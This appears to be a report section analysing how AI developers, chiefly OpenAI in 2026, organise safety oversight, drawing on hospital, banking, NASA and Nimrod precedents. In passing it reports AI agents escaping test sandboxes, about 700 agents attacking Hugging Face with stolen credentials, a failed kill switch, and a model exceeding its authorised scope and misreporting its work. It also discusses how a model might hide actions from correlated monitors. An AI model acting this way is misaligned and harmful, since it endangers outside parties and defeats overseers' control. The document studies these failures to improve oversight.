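The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal, bell-shaped curve, in standard deviations. The expert stops 90% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. The novice stops 60% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Pressure doesn't change the expert's d′. If the expert now stops only 60% of unsafe releases, z for safe releases must be 0.25 − 2.56 = −2.31, which means the expert stops about 1% of them.

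The same method gives two more cases. One is a novice who gives in to the same pressure and also wrongly stops only about 1 safe release. The other is a very cautious novice who objects on slight evidence in order to catch as many unsafe releases as the expert.

| Reviewer | Unsafe releases stopped, of 10 | Unsafe releases missed | Safe releases wrongly stopped, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9 | 1 | 9 |
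| Novice | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Expert under pressure | 6 | 4 | About 1 |
| Novice under pressure | About 2 | About 8 | About 1 |
| Very cautious novice | 9 | 1 | About 36 |

The expert under pressure misses 4 unsafe releases, the same number as the novice under no pressure. A company that replaces the novice with an expert and then pushes the expert to ship therefore avoids no more unsafe releases than before, though it has fewer needless delays. Expertise still matters under pressure, since the novice under pressure misses about 8. A novice can make up for a lack of skill with caution, but only by stopping 36 safe releases, which few companies would tolerate for long.

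Whether the higher threshold is a mistake depends on how much worse it is to miss an unsafe release than to stop a safe one. Suppose it is K times as bad. If wrongly stopping a safe release counts as one unit of harm, the errors of the expert without pressure add up to K + 9 units, and those of the expert under pressure add up to 4K + 1. The totals are equal when K is 8/3, or about 2.7, and above that the pressure does more harm than good. Since OpenAI's framework is about events that could kill thousands of people, K ought to be far above 2.7 for the releases it covers, even if most unsafe releases would never lead to such an event. But the developer bears the whole loss from a delay, while much of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on other people, so people inside the company may underestimate K.

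The expert under pressure may also look like the better judge. Six of the seven releases they stop are unsafe, compared with 9 of 18 for the expert under no pressure. Colleagues will remember a delay that proved unnecessary, but the harm from a missed problem may not appear for months, and people may never trace it back to the review. A safety leader who wants a reputation for good judgement therefore has some reason to object less often than they should.

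Pressure would probably do more damage in practice than in this example, which assumes that pressure changes only the threshold. A hurried reviewer also has fewer tests to go on, which lowers d′. Real releases aren't simply safe or unsafe, and leaders can often add a safeguard instead of stopping a launch. No one can calculate d′ for an actual safety leader, because there are too few decisions and it's seldom clear afterwards which were right.

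The distinction is still useful in judging appointments such as Scandinaro's. A more experienced head of Preparedness might have supplied better evidence, but OpenAI's chief executive would still have decided how much evidence was enough to delay a launch.

### Hospitals run by doctors

Research on hospitals provides the most direct evidence on whether leaders who know an organisation's work run it better. Goodall described her 2011 paper, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, as the first empirical test of the idea. She used a popular media guide's 2009 rankings to select the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart and heart surgery. She traced the careers of the 300 chief executives and classified them as physicians or non-physician managers. Hospitals led by physicians tended to have higher quality rankings, and the association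 was strong.

Several things besides better leadership could explain the result. A prestigious hospital may find it easier to attract an eminent doctor as chief executive, in which case the quality came first. Hospitals with a strong research tradition may both rank well and prefer to promote doctors. Every hospital in the sample was already in a top 100, so the study can't show whether doctors are better at running average or failing hospitals. Some hospitals may also appear in more than one of the three lists, so the 300 cases may not all be independent. Goodall herself said that her snapshot results "do not prove that doctors make the best heads of hospitals", and called for research that followed hospitals over time, according to Healthcare in Europe's *The best hospitals are run by physicians* (2011).

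Later reviews reached similar findings but did not remove the difficulty. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (Sarto and Veronesi, 2016) reviewed quantitative studies of acute hospitals. According to the summary in *Medicine and management in European hospitals*, it found that clinical leadership had mostly positive effects on various measures, though a handful of studies found worse financial or social performance. *Medical leadership, a systematic narrative review* (Clay-Williams and colleagues, 2017) found modest support for having doctors on governing boards, but few studies that directly compared medical with non-medical managers. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024) included only quantitative studies that made this comparison.

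One European project is more useful here because it examined doctors' authority as well as their presence. Rotar and colleagues compared doctors' involvement in hospital governance across 19 OECD countries and studied its effects in a smaller sample of seven countries. According to *Medicine and management in European hospitals*, hospitals had gone further in introducing quality management systems where doctor managers had formal responsibility for decisions. This fits the view that expertise does more good when its holder can act on it. But it is only an association, and hospitals that already cared about quality may have been more willing to give doctors power. Introducing a quality system also doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed.

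These findings apply only loosely to AI safety leaders. The hospital rankings measure overall quality, while the Preparedness Framework is about rare disasters, which an organisation could avoid for decades through luck alone. Goodall also studied chief executives, who run the whole organisation, whereas a safety leader usually has to persuade someone above them to delay a project.

The comparison between professions is also partly misleading. A doctor who runs a hospital knows its main work firsthand. The equivalent at an AI developer is a machine-learning researcher who runs the company or its safety teams, and that person may have no safety background. Avoiding harm to patients is part of every doctor's training, but most machine-learning researchers have had far less training in avoiding harm. If the hospital findings carry over, they therefore support choosing McCandlish over a general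 manager, but they are little help in judging whether an alignment researcher would have been better than McCandlish.

### Experts who took more risk

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied independent directors of American banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis, and their shares did worse once it arrived, even though these directors should have been better able than most to understand what their banks were buying.

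There are at least two possible explanations, and in neither did expertise on the board make these banks cautious. The directors may have understood the risks and favoured them. A bank's shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while creditors and the government may absorb much of the loss if it fails badly, so a director who represents shareholders and understands complex investments could reasonably encourage more of them. In the terms of the invented example, such a director would have good discrimination and a high threshold for objecting. Alternatively, banks that already planned to expand into complicated products may have recruited directors who understood them, in which case the expertise caused none of the risk.

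The directors were experts in finance, not in preventing financial disasters, so the study doesn't show how people with a career in risk control would have behaved. (Chief risk officers worked in risk control at banks, but their authority is a separate question.) The closest parallel to these directors at an AI developer is again a researcher who has spent years making models more capable. That person may understand a new model's dangers very well and also be the most excited about its possibilities.

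Product safety is closer to the problem facing AI developers than bank profits are. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) examined product recalls at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options were more likely to have product safety problems. Options can reward risk-taking because their holders gain when the share price rises but don't share the loss when it falls. The study examined pay rather than careers, so it can't show whether a chief executive with a safety background would have resisted the incentive. But it suggests that people appointing a safety leader should consider the leader's bonus as well as their CV, and the bonuses of anyone who can overrule them.

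### Robinson's case for nuclear and aviation experts

The best-known recent argument for bringing a different kind of expertise into AI developers is Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which he published in *The Atlantic* when he left the company after three and a half years. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wanted AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise that other fields already have. He also wanted them to wait for new science before building much more capable systems, so that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

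Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He accepted that this had worked for chatbots. In a radio interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy than OpenAI's earlier systems did. He argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", as Asianet Newsable reported, and pointed to the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face and to a model that got around its internet restrictions. Tom's Hardware adds a third case from the essay, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

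Robinson used "redundancy" to mean that one person's mistake should never be enough to cause a disaster. His example in the interview was an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Airlines expect this to happen sometimes, so they have other protections to catch the error before anyone gets hurt. Robinson thought that AI developers lacked such protections and that governments could require them. He thought AI needed them more than nuclear power does, because an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown. He also worried about smaller failures, including groups of agents that act without human permission.

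According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. The Indian Express quotes a spokesperson as saying that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI has some evidence for this, since it paused training in August and September 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the reply doesn't address Robinson's request for people from other hazardous industries. The four outside firms that OpenAI signed up in November all specialise in AI, and the framework allows but doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to consult experts from elsewhere.

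The main objection to Robinson's proposal is that nuclear and aviation engineers work with hazards they understand much better. A reactor engineer can calculate how quickly fuel will heat up if the cooling fails and look up how often a particular kind of pump has broken down. An airline can draw on the records of millions of flights. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model will do in a new situation and no useful estimate of how often it will misbehave, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

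Robinson partly concedes this by asking for new science as well. Constantin quotes him as writing that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". This is convincing for checklists, backups and careful planning. It doesn't apply to alignment, where an expert in containment buildings can't help much because nobody in any industry knows how to make a highly capable model reliably want the right things. Robinson acknowledged the limits of containment in the WBOI interview. He asked what would happen if a model became better at leaving its sandbox than people were at keeping it in, and said safety would then depend on the model wanting to do the right thing.

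Redundancy shows both the strength and the limits of the comparison. In another example with invented numbers, two monitoring systems each miss one in 10 dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both will miss one in 100. But if the second system also misses half the actions that get past the first, both will miss one in 20, five times as many. AI safeguards seem especially prone to this problem because a model that has learned to hide its actions from one monitor may be able to hide them from the other, whereas a broken pump doesn't disable its backup.

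Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure. They give backup systems different designs, locations and power supplies so that the same fault is less likely to disable them all. An experienced nuclear engineer might therefore quickly ask how many of a developer's layers of protection rely on the same model, network or team. The engineer would need an AI researcher to answer, but the question is valuable, and people who have spent their careers improving models may be less used to asking it.

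A different objection is that these industries, as Tom's Hardware points out, learned from disasters that killed thousands of people over many decades, which is the process Robinson wants AI companies to abandon. Their procedures may therefore fit the accidents that produced them better than they fit the failures of AI. But this history is also a reason to borrow from them. If some AI accidents would be irreversible, developers can't count on learning from their own disasters, so lessons from aviation are worth having even if they only partly fit AI.

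Trial and error has benefits that careful planning would struggle to replace. OpenAI discovered new kinds of failure in its long-running model by letting employees use it, and a longer planning period might not have revealed them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can still recover from the mistakes they make this way. OpenAI stopped and investigated after both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. Robinson fears that a future failure will leave no chance to do so, and neither side can show when that will become true.

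Hiring outside experts would not be enough on its own either. Robinson described his former colleagues at OpenAI as smart and hard-working, and blamed the company's constant sprint from one launch to the next. According to Mint, he wrote that its culture leads to a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". If he is right, OpenAI's problem is at least as much how serious a danger must seem before people object as whether they can recognise it. A nuclear plant engineer hired as an adviser, with the same launch dates and no power to move them, would be in much the same position as the expert under pressure in the invented example. The experts Robinson wants would probably be most useful in charge of containment, emergency shutdown and incident investigation, where their experience applies most directly, with enough authority to keep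 a model switched off until they are satisfied.

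## Whether safety should answer to research and product leaders

A safety leader who wants to delay a launch usually has to persuade a boss first, so it matters who that boss is. OpenAI changed its safety reporting line in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary in a small newsletter. If so, a warning from Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, reaches the chief executive only after passing through two managers who are also responsible for making models more capable.

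Both managers lead research, not product. A research leader mainly wants training runs to continue and produce better models, while a product leader mainly wants to launch on time. A research leader's conflict with safety therefore begins earlier, during research, which is when OpenAI's models escaped in July and September. Anthropic combines the safety and research roles even more closely, since its Responsible Scaling Officer is probably still its chief science officer.

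The merger was also a smaller change than it may seem. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The chief executive already had the final decision on releases under the Preparedness Framework, so the merger changed who hears an objection first more than who makes the final decision.

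### The case for joining safety to research

Chen's main reason was speed. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", PYMNTS reported. A hypothetical example shows how this could favour a merger. Suppose a group outside research needs 10 working days to get to know a new model and review it. That is about 8% of the working time between releases if they are 26 weeks apart, but a third if they are six weeks apart. Reviewers who have followed the model since training began might need only three days.

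But short cycles also make it more tempting to trim the review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the description was unfair. If there was a cut, the merger didn't cause it, because the merger came 15 months later. If faster releases strain the safety work, a company can reorganise the work or slow the releases. Chen's memo doesn't rule out slowing them, but a safety leader whose boss runs research may find that harder to propose.

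Chen also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", he told Wired. Earlier involvement is probably the best argument for the merger. If an agent keeps exceeding its instructions, a safety researcher on the training team can change the tasks and rewards that taught it to do so, while a reviewer who first sees it a week before launch can ask for a delay or another monitor.

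However, this researcher would then be judging their own work. Early involvement improves the safeguards, but someone else still needs to decide whether they are good enough. A role in "shaping" a launch decision is also weaker than the power to stop the launch.

Combining the teams could also give safety staff better information, because people in the same department hear about plans before anyone writes them down. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

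However, safety staff can get information from researchers without reporting to the same boss. According to ITPro, OpenAI gives its four outside assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). If OpenAI can do this for outsiders, it could do at least as much for a separate safety department. It is harder to write rules that ensure people share informal knowledge. A reviewer in another department might never learn that a researcher has doubts about a training run, so the case for combining safety with research seems right on this point.

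Finally, a separate team is easy to ignore. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team, he said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By contrast, a vice president who runs research can tell researchers to fix something.

Superalignment was a research team, though, and there is no sign that it could stop a product. Its fate gives reason to doubt separate teams without power, but it doesn't show how a separate department with a veto would have fared. The advantage of a joint leader also depends on who holds the job. Glaese came from alignment, but a successor who had spent a career making models more capable would have the same authority over the safety teams.

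### The case for keeping them apart

The main objection to the merger is a conflict of interest, because one person now has to make research progress and also consider whether it is safe to continue. This can distort decisions even if that person is sincere. When a test result is ambiguous, Glaese can delay her own department's project or accept a plausible explanation, and over time she may want stronger evidence of danger before stopping work.

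Supporters of the merger can reply that somebody has to weigh progress against safety anyway, and that a leader who suffers the consequences of both kinds of mistake may do it better than two departments each pushing its own side. A research chief with no responsibility for safety could treat an escape as somebody else's failure. This argument has some force, since OpenAI's researchers lost weeks of training to the pauses that followed its incidents. But much of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and no internal arrangement makes a vice president suffer that harm.

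Pay and promotion also put indirect pressure on safety staff. A safety researcher who knows that the person who decides on promotions wants a training run to continue may keep a worry to themselves without being told to. How strong this pressure is at OpenAI is unclear without details of how the company sets its safety staff's goals and bonuses.

A company could weaken the pressure without moving anyone to another department. For example, a board committee could set the pay of the head of safety systems and a few senior testers, who would keep working beside the researchers. A separate department also wouldn't remove every financial incentive. A safety leader who owns shares would gain from a successful stock-market listing no matter who sets their salary. OpenAI is preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI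 Risk Team* (2026).

Perhaps the most serious concern is that a joint leader can settle objections before anyone else sees them. Suppose a tester wants 14 more days to find out why an agent ignored a command to stop, and the researcher in charge of training offers one. If they worked for different executives, a serious disagreement would have to go to someone above both executives, but if they both work for Glaese, she can choose four days herself. She may be right, but the report to OpenAI's leadership might mention only a four-day investigation, so neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board would know that the tester had asked for 14.

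But a chief executive who received every such dispute would soon stop reading them. Glaese could keep settling most of them if the tester had a right to add a dissent to the report. The people above her could then decide whether the extra ten days mattered.

Several senior people who might have taken up an objection also left OpenAI that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams. However, executives outside safety were leaving too.

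A developer could keep safety staff inside research and give the final judgement on their work to someone else. This would address many of the arguments on both sides, since those for joining safety with research mostly concern how to do safety work well, and those for separation mostly concern who should judge it.

### Three lines of responsibility

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk among three lines. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts this arrangement for AI developers. Managers in the first line build the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line helps them with specialist knowledge, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports directly to the board.

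| Line | Who would belong to it in Schuett's proposal | Nearest equivalent at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First: owns the risk | Research leads, up to the chief scientific or technology officer | Research teams and most of the safety teams |
| Second: oversees the first | A chief risk officer's team, with legal and compliance staff | The Safety Advisory Group, in part |
| Third: audits both | Internal auditors who report to the board | No known equivalent for AI risk |

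If a developer were training an agent that might try to leave its sandbox, the research lead would be responsible for that risk, and safety engineers on the same team would build the monitors. Staff under a chief risk officer would help the engineers decide what the monitors had to catch, then question the evidence that the monitors caught it. Internal auditors would check whether alerts reached a person and whether the risk staff had ever challenged anything. They would report any failure to the board's audit committee.

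Schuett proposes that the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Press accounts of the July merger don't mention a similar reporting line to the board for Jain. Part-time directors depend heavily on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues that they need an independent ally inside the company, and he gives this role to internal audit.

On this view, OpenAI was not wrong to put safety engineers under research, because much of their work belongs in the first line. It would be a problem if the company also treated those engineers as the second line. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

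The three lines of defense model does not give the second line a veto. Schuett places legal staff who only advise in the second line and those responsible for ensuring compliance in the first. A developer that wanted separate safety authority would have to add it, perhaps by requiring the chief risk officer's signature before training continued on an AI model at the Critical threshold. Research leaders could appeal to a board committee, and safety engineers could still work on the training run every day.

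This would take time, money and scarce staff. An extra review slows each decision, and two teams may run nearly the same test. Schuett thinks some duplication is acceptable when the risk is catastrophic, because a gap in oversight would be worse. Hiring is a harder problem because few people know both AI and risk management. A developer would have to train AI experts in risk management or risk managers in AI. In 2022 Schuett described AI-specific internal auditing as a profession "still in its infancy". Large technology companies already had internal auditors who could learn about AI, but most smaller developers would have had to build an internal audit function from scratch.

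More reviewers can also weaken responsibility. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A research lead may take less care, expecting the risk officer to check, while the risk officer assumes that the research lead already has. Second-line staff may work so closely with people seeking profits that they adopt similar attitudes to risk, or may lack the skill to challenge them. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This problem was one of the reasons for combining the teams. Internal auditors in other industries have sometimes stepped in too late or sided with management.

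There is also little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisations followed it, but this shows only that it is popular. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, however, and perceived risk may fall without any change in actual risk. The case for three lines therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on evidence about separate authority from accident inquiries and bank data.

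### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

A few weeks after the merger, OpenAI and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether the company had disbanded the Preparedness team. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its stock-market listing. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also presented it as part of a wider restructuring.

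OpenAI gave identical denials to The Next Web and ETV Bharat: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team".

Both accounts could be partly true, since a team can keep its name after its members move to other groups. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which summarises the Financial Times report, describes the loss of a central team as the main change. A list of the team's members, managers and duties in June and in August would settle most of the disagreement.

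Whether anyone still looks at all the risks together matters more than the name. The Next Web originally wrote that no single team did this any more. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, since the research leader for each risk reports to her, but she was also running the rest of safety systems. Schuett warns that gaps appear when two teams each assume the other is dealing with a risk. For example, a cyber specialist might measure how well agents can break into computers, while an alignment specialist measures how often agents exceed their instructions. Unless somebody combines the findings, neither may ask what skilled agents would do after escaping.

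Dividing the work also has advantages. A biologist who works beside other biologists may notice a new danger sooner than a central team would. The old team also had a conflict of its own. According to The Next Web, it both assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, so some of its members may have judged safeguards their own team had designed.

### What the July attack can show

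Critics of OpenAI's reorganisation connect it with the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that two OpenAI models carried out the attack after escaping from a test. The models ran as many separate agents, and METR later found that about 700 had taken part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). The Insider's Russian press account, *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ* (2026), says that the agents used stolen credentials and that Altman called the episode the most serious the company knew of.

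The merger is very unlikely to have caused the attack. Wired reported the merger on 10 July and the attack began the next day, so OpenAI had almost certainly chosen the test and built its containment under the earlier arrangement. The merger was not a response to the attack either, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Any break-up of Preparedness at the end of July came too late to have caused the attack.

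If anything, the attack is evidence against the earlier arrangement, in which OpenAI had separate heads for its Preparedness team and safety systems. But safety was not independent under that arrangement either, so the attack is weak evidence of how a safety department with separate authority would have performed.

In September an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's incidents to too few measures for detecting misalignment and to models that had advanced faster than expected, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. OpenAI later replayed recorded activity from the attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after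 models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

This suggests that better monitoring could have prevented most of the harm if somebody had acted on the alert. However, the replay is a generous test because the engineers already knew what kind of attack to detect. The September escape is a fairer test. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached the internet.

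Reporting lines could still have mattered indirectly, because somebody decides what to monitor. If safety staff had asked for this monitoring before July and a research manager had refused because it would slow the work, that would support separating safety from research. If they hadn't asked because nobody had told them how the test would run, that would support integrating the two. The quicker response in September fits Chen's case for integration, but OpenAI would probably have improved its alarms after such an attack whatever its reporting structure.

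### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. She also described a trade-off between making the model respect its limits and keeping it from getting lazy and giving up when a task got difficult. According to CBS News, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models.

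This disproves the strongest claim against the merger, that a safety team under research will never get a release stopped. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, so they were evidently able to pass the warning up the merged organisation. Joint work can also help because training that makes a model more persistent may also make it more likely to exceed its instructions. But a separate safety reviewer could have ignored the model's laziness and checked only whether it stayed within its limits.

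The decision is still weak evidence about whether the reporting line works. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. A release that went wrong that week would have been exceptionally embarrassing, so even a company with a poor safety structure might have waited.

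OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weak evidence that its structure was good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good structure would have held the model back 90% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. Someone who initially put the probability that OpenAI's structure was good at 50% should then raise it to 60%, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6).

Product leaders may also have had their own reasons to wait, since customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised and then describes its work badly. A model that customers would love but that mainly endangered other people would be a harder test of the reporting line. Jain's remarks also don't show whether she could have stopped the release if Chen or Altman had wanted to go ahead. If they all agreed, the decision to wait didn't test the reporting line.

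### Records that would show whether reporting lines mattered

Internal records of disagreements would be much better evidence than the order of public events, but they would need to cover the months both before and after July 2026. Some of these records would be directly relevant to what Chen and his critics claim.

| Record | Finding that would favour joining | Finding that would favour separation |
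|---|---|---|
| Safety staff's requests to change a training run, with dates and replies | After July, staff ask earlier and researchers agree more often | Managers refuse more often as deadlines approach |
| Early drafts of risk reports and the versions that leadership read | Serious doubts survive in the final version | Managers soften or remove them |
| Days of testing that staff requested and received | The gap narrows after July | The gap widens after July |
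| Goals and bonus terms for safety leaders and testers | They reward people for finding problems early | They depend on release dates or gains in capability |

To compare the periods before and after the merger, it would be fairer to match disputes of similar seriousness than to count objections. The comparison should cover how long each dispute took to settle, who settled it and whether anyone outside research heard about it. A simple count would be misleading because OpenAI's models became more capable during 2026, its monitoring improved and politicians paid it more attention, and any of these changes could affect the number of objections. A low count would also be hard to interpret, since staff might have fixed problems early or stopped complaining.

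The history of the monitoring system might be the most revealing record. It should show who first proposed the checks that OpenAI added after the attack, what they would have cost, and who, if anyone, rejected them. It should also show whether safety staff knew about the July test in advance.

Outsiders may see some of this. According to thezvi, Apollo Research is to receive records of training interventions and of behaviour that monitors flagged. Those records should help show what went wrong with a model, but may not show which manager overruled whom. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro reported in November, could reveal more. The state alleges 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To support the claim about culture, the state's lawyers have good reason to look for emails and draft reports in which somebody asked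 for more time and a manager refused.

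## What aviation, spaceflight and banking show about separate safety authority

Outsiders can't yet see who overruled whom inside an AI developer. They can in some older industries, because investigators read the memos and questioned the managers after a disaster. Inquiries into the losses of a space shuttle, a military aircraft and two airliners all examined what safety staff could stop and whom they depended on. Research on banks, unlike the inquiries, covers enough organisations to compare those with strong risk officers against those without.

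### Columbia and the shuttle programme's own margins

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the shuttle programme and the field centres that worked on it still funded the people who checked the shuttle. Programme managers also had a schedule to keep while NASA's shuttle budget and workforce shrank, falling by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

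On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken from orbit, but the managers in charge of the flight did not try to get them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

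The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the foam did. Safety staff in the shuttle programme had stayed silent and so, the board concluded, could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their stated mission. Engineers who worried about the wing had to prove that it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Without pictures of the wing, the engineers could not prove that it was unsafe.

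The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch and "decide what is and is not an anomalous event", according to Spaceflight Now, and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA's headquarters safety office would get its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety. Programme managers would still run the shuttle, but they could no longer waive the requirements themselves. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes.

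In 2005 NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, with named engineers under him responsible for particular systems. A year later it passed much of this authority to engineering managers at its field centres. These managers worked more closely with the hardware, but also with the programmes they might have to stop.

The shuttle flew again in July 2005, although an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of only 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted carried out first, according to BTW Media. Another large piece of foam came off the tank during that launch, and NASA grounded the shuttles to redesign the part. Before the next flight, in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned another area of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew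 could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials did not appeal, and the crew came home safely.

This was a clear improvement on 2003. The two people responsible for engineering and safety objected openly, and Griffin had to give his reasons for overruling them. But they did not have a veto. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, since even a flight with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would usually land safely.

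The same problem makes the whole reform hard to judge. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. The later record therefore fits a successful reform, but fits no improvement almost as well. NASA also changed the tank and inspected the shuttle in orbit on later flights, so even a much longer safe record wouldn't show what the new authority had contributed.

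### Nimrod and a regulator inside the ministry

Before 2006, Britain's Ministry of Defence divided responsibility for airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely, among the armed services, its procurement staff and contractors. The project team managing the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, had to judge whether the old fleet was safe while also keeping it flying and cutting its costs.

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 service personnel on board died (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The aircraft already had a safety case, as OpenAI hopes its training runs eventually will. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the case with the project team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. All three missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the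 barrister who led the inquiry, found that people had assumed an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. He also criticised QinetiQ for approving work it had not properly checked. Review by a separate company does little good if the reviewer expects to find nothing wrong.

Haddon-Cave recommended a single regulator for military airworthiness. It would cover all three services and the procurement organisation and report directly to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. This reporting line bypasses the people who need the aircraft to fly. In his statement on the government's response, Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the decision to put a three-star officer in charge, a rank that commanders would find hard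 to ignore. He also welcomed a new structure of "duty holders", named commanders who are personally responsible for the safety of the flying they control, even with a separate regulator in place.

The regulator opened on 1 April 2010 as the Military Aviation Authority. According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 62 of the 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle. It rejected four, including a proposal that the regulator take over the "release to service", the formal permission for a type of military aircraft to fly.

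This is the decision that most resembles the release of an AI model, and even after 14 deaths the government did not give it to the separate safety body. A reasonable argument for this is that a regulator that approved an aircraft would later have to judge its own approval, and commanders might stop feeling responsible for the aircraft. But this arrangement depends on the regulator being able to stop an aircraft that somebody else has wrongly released.

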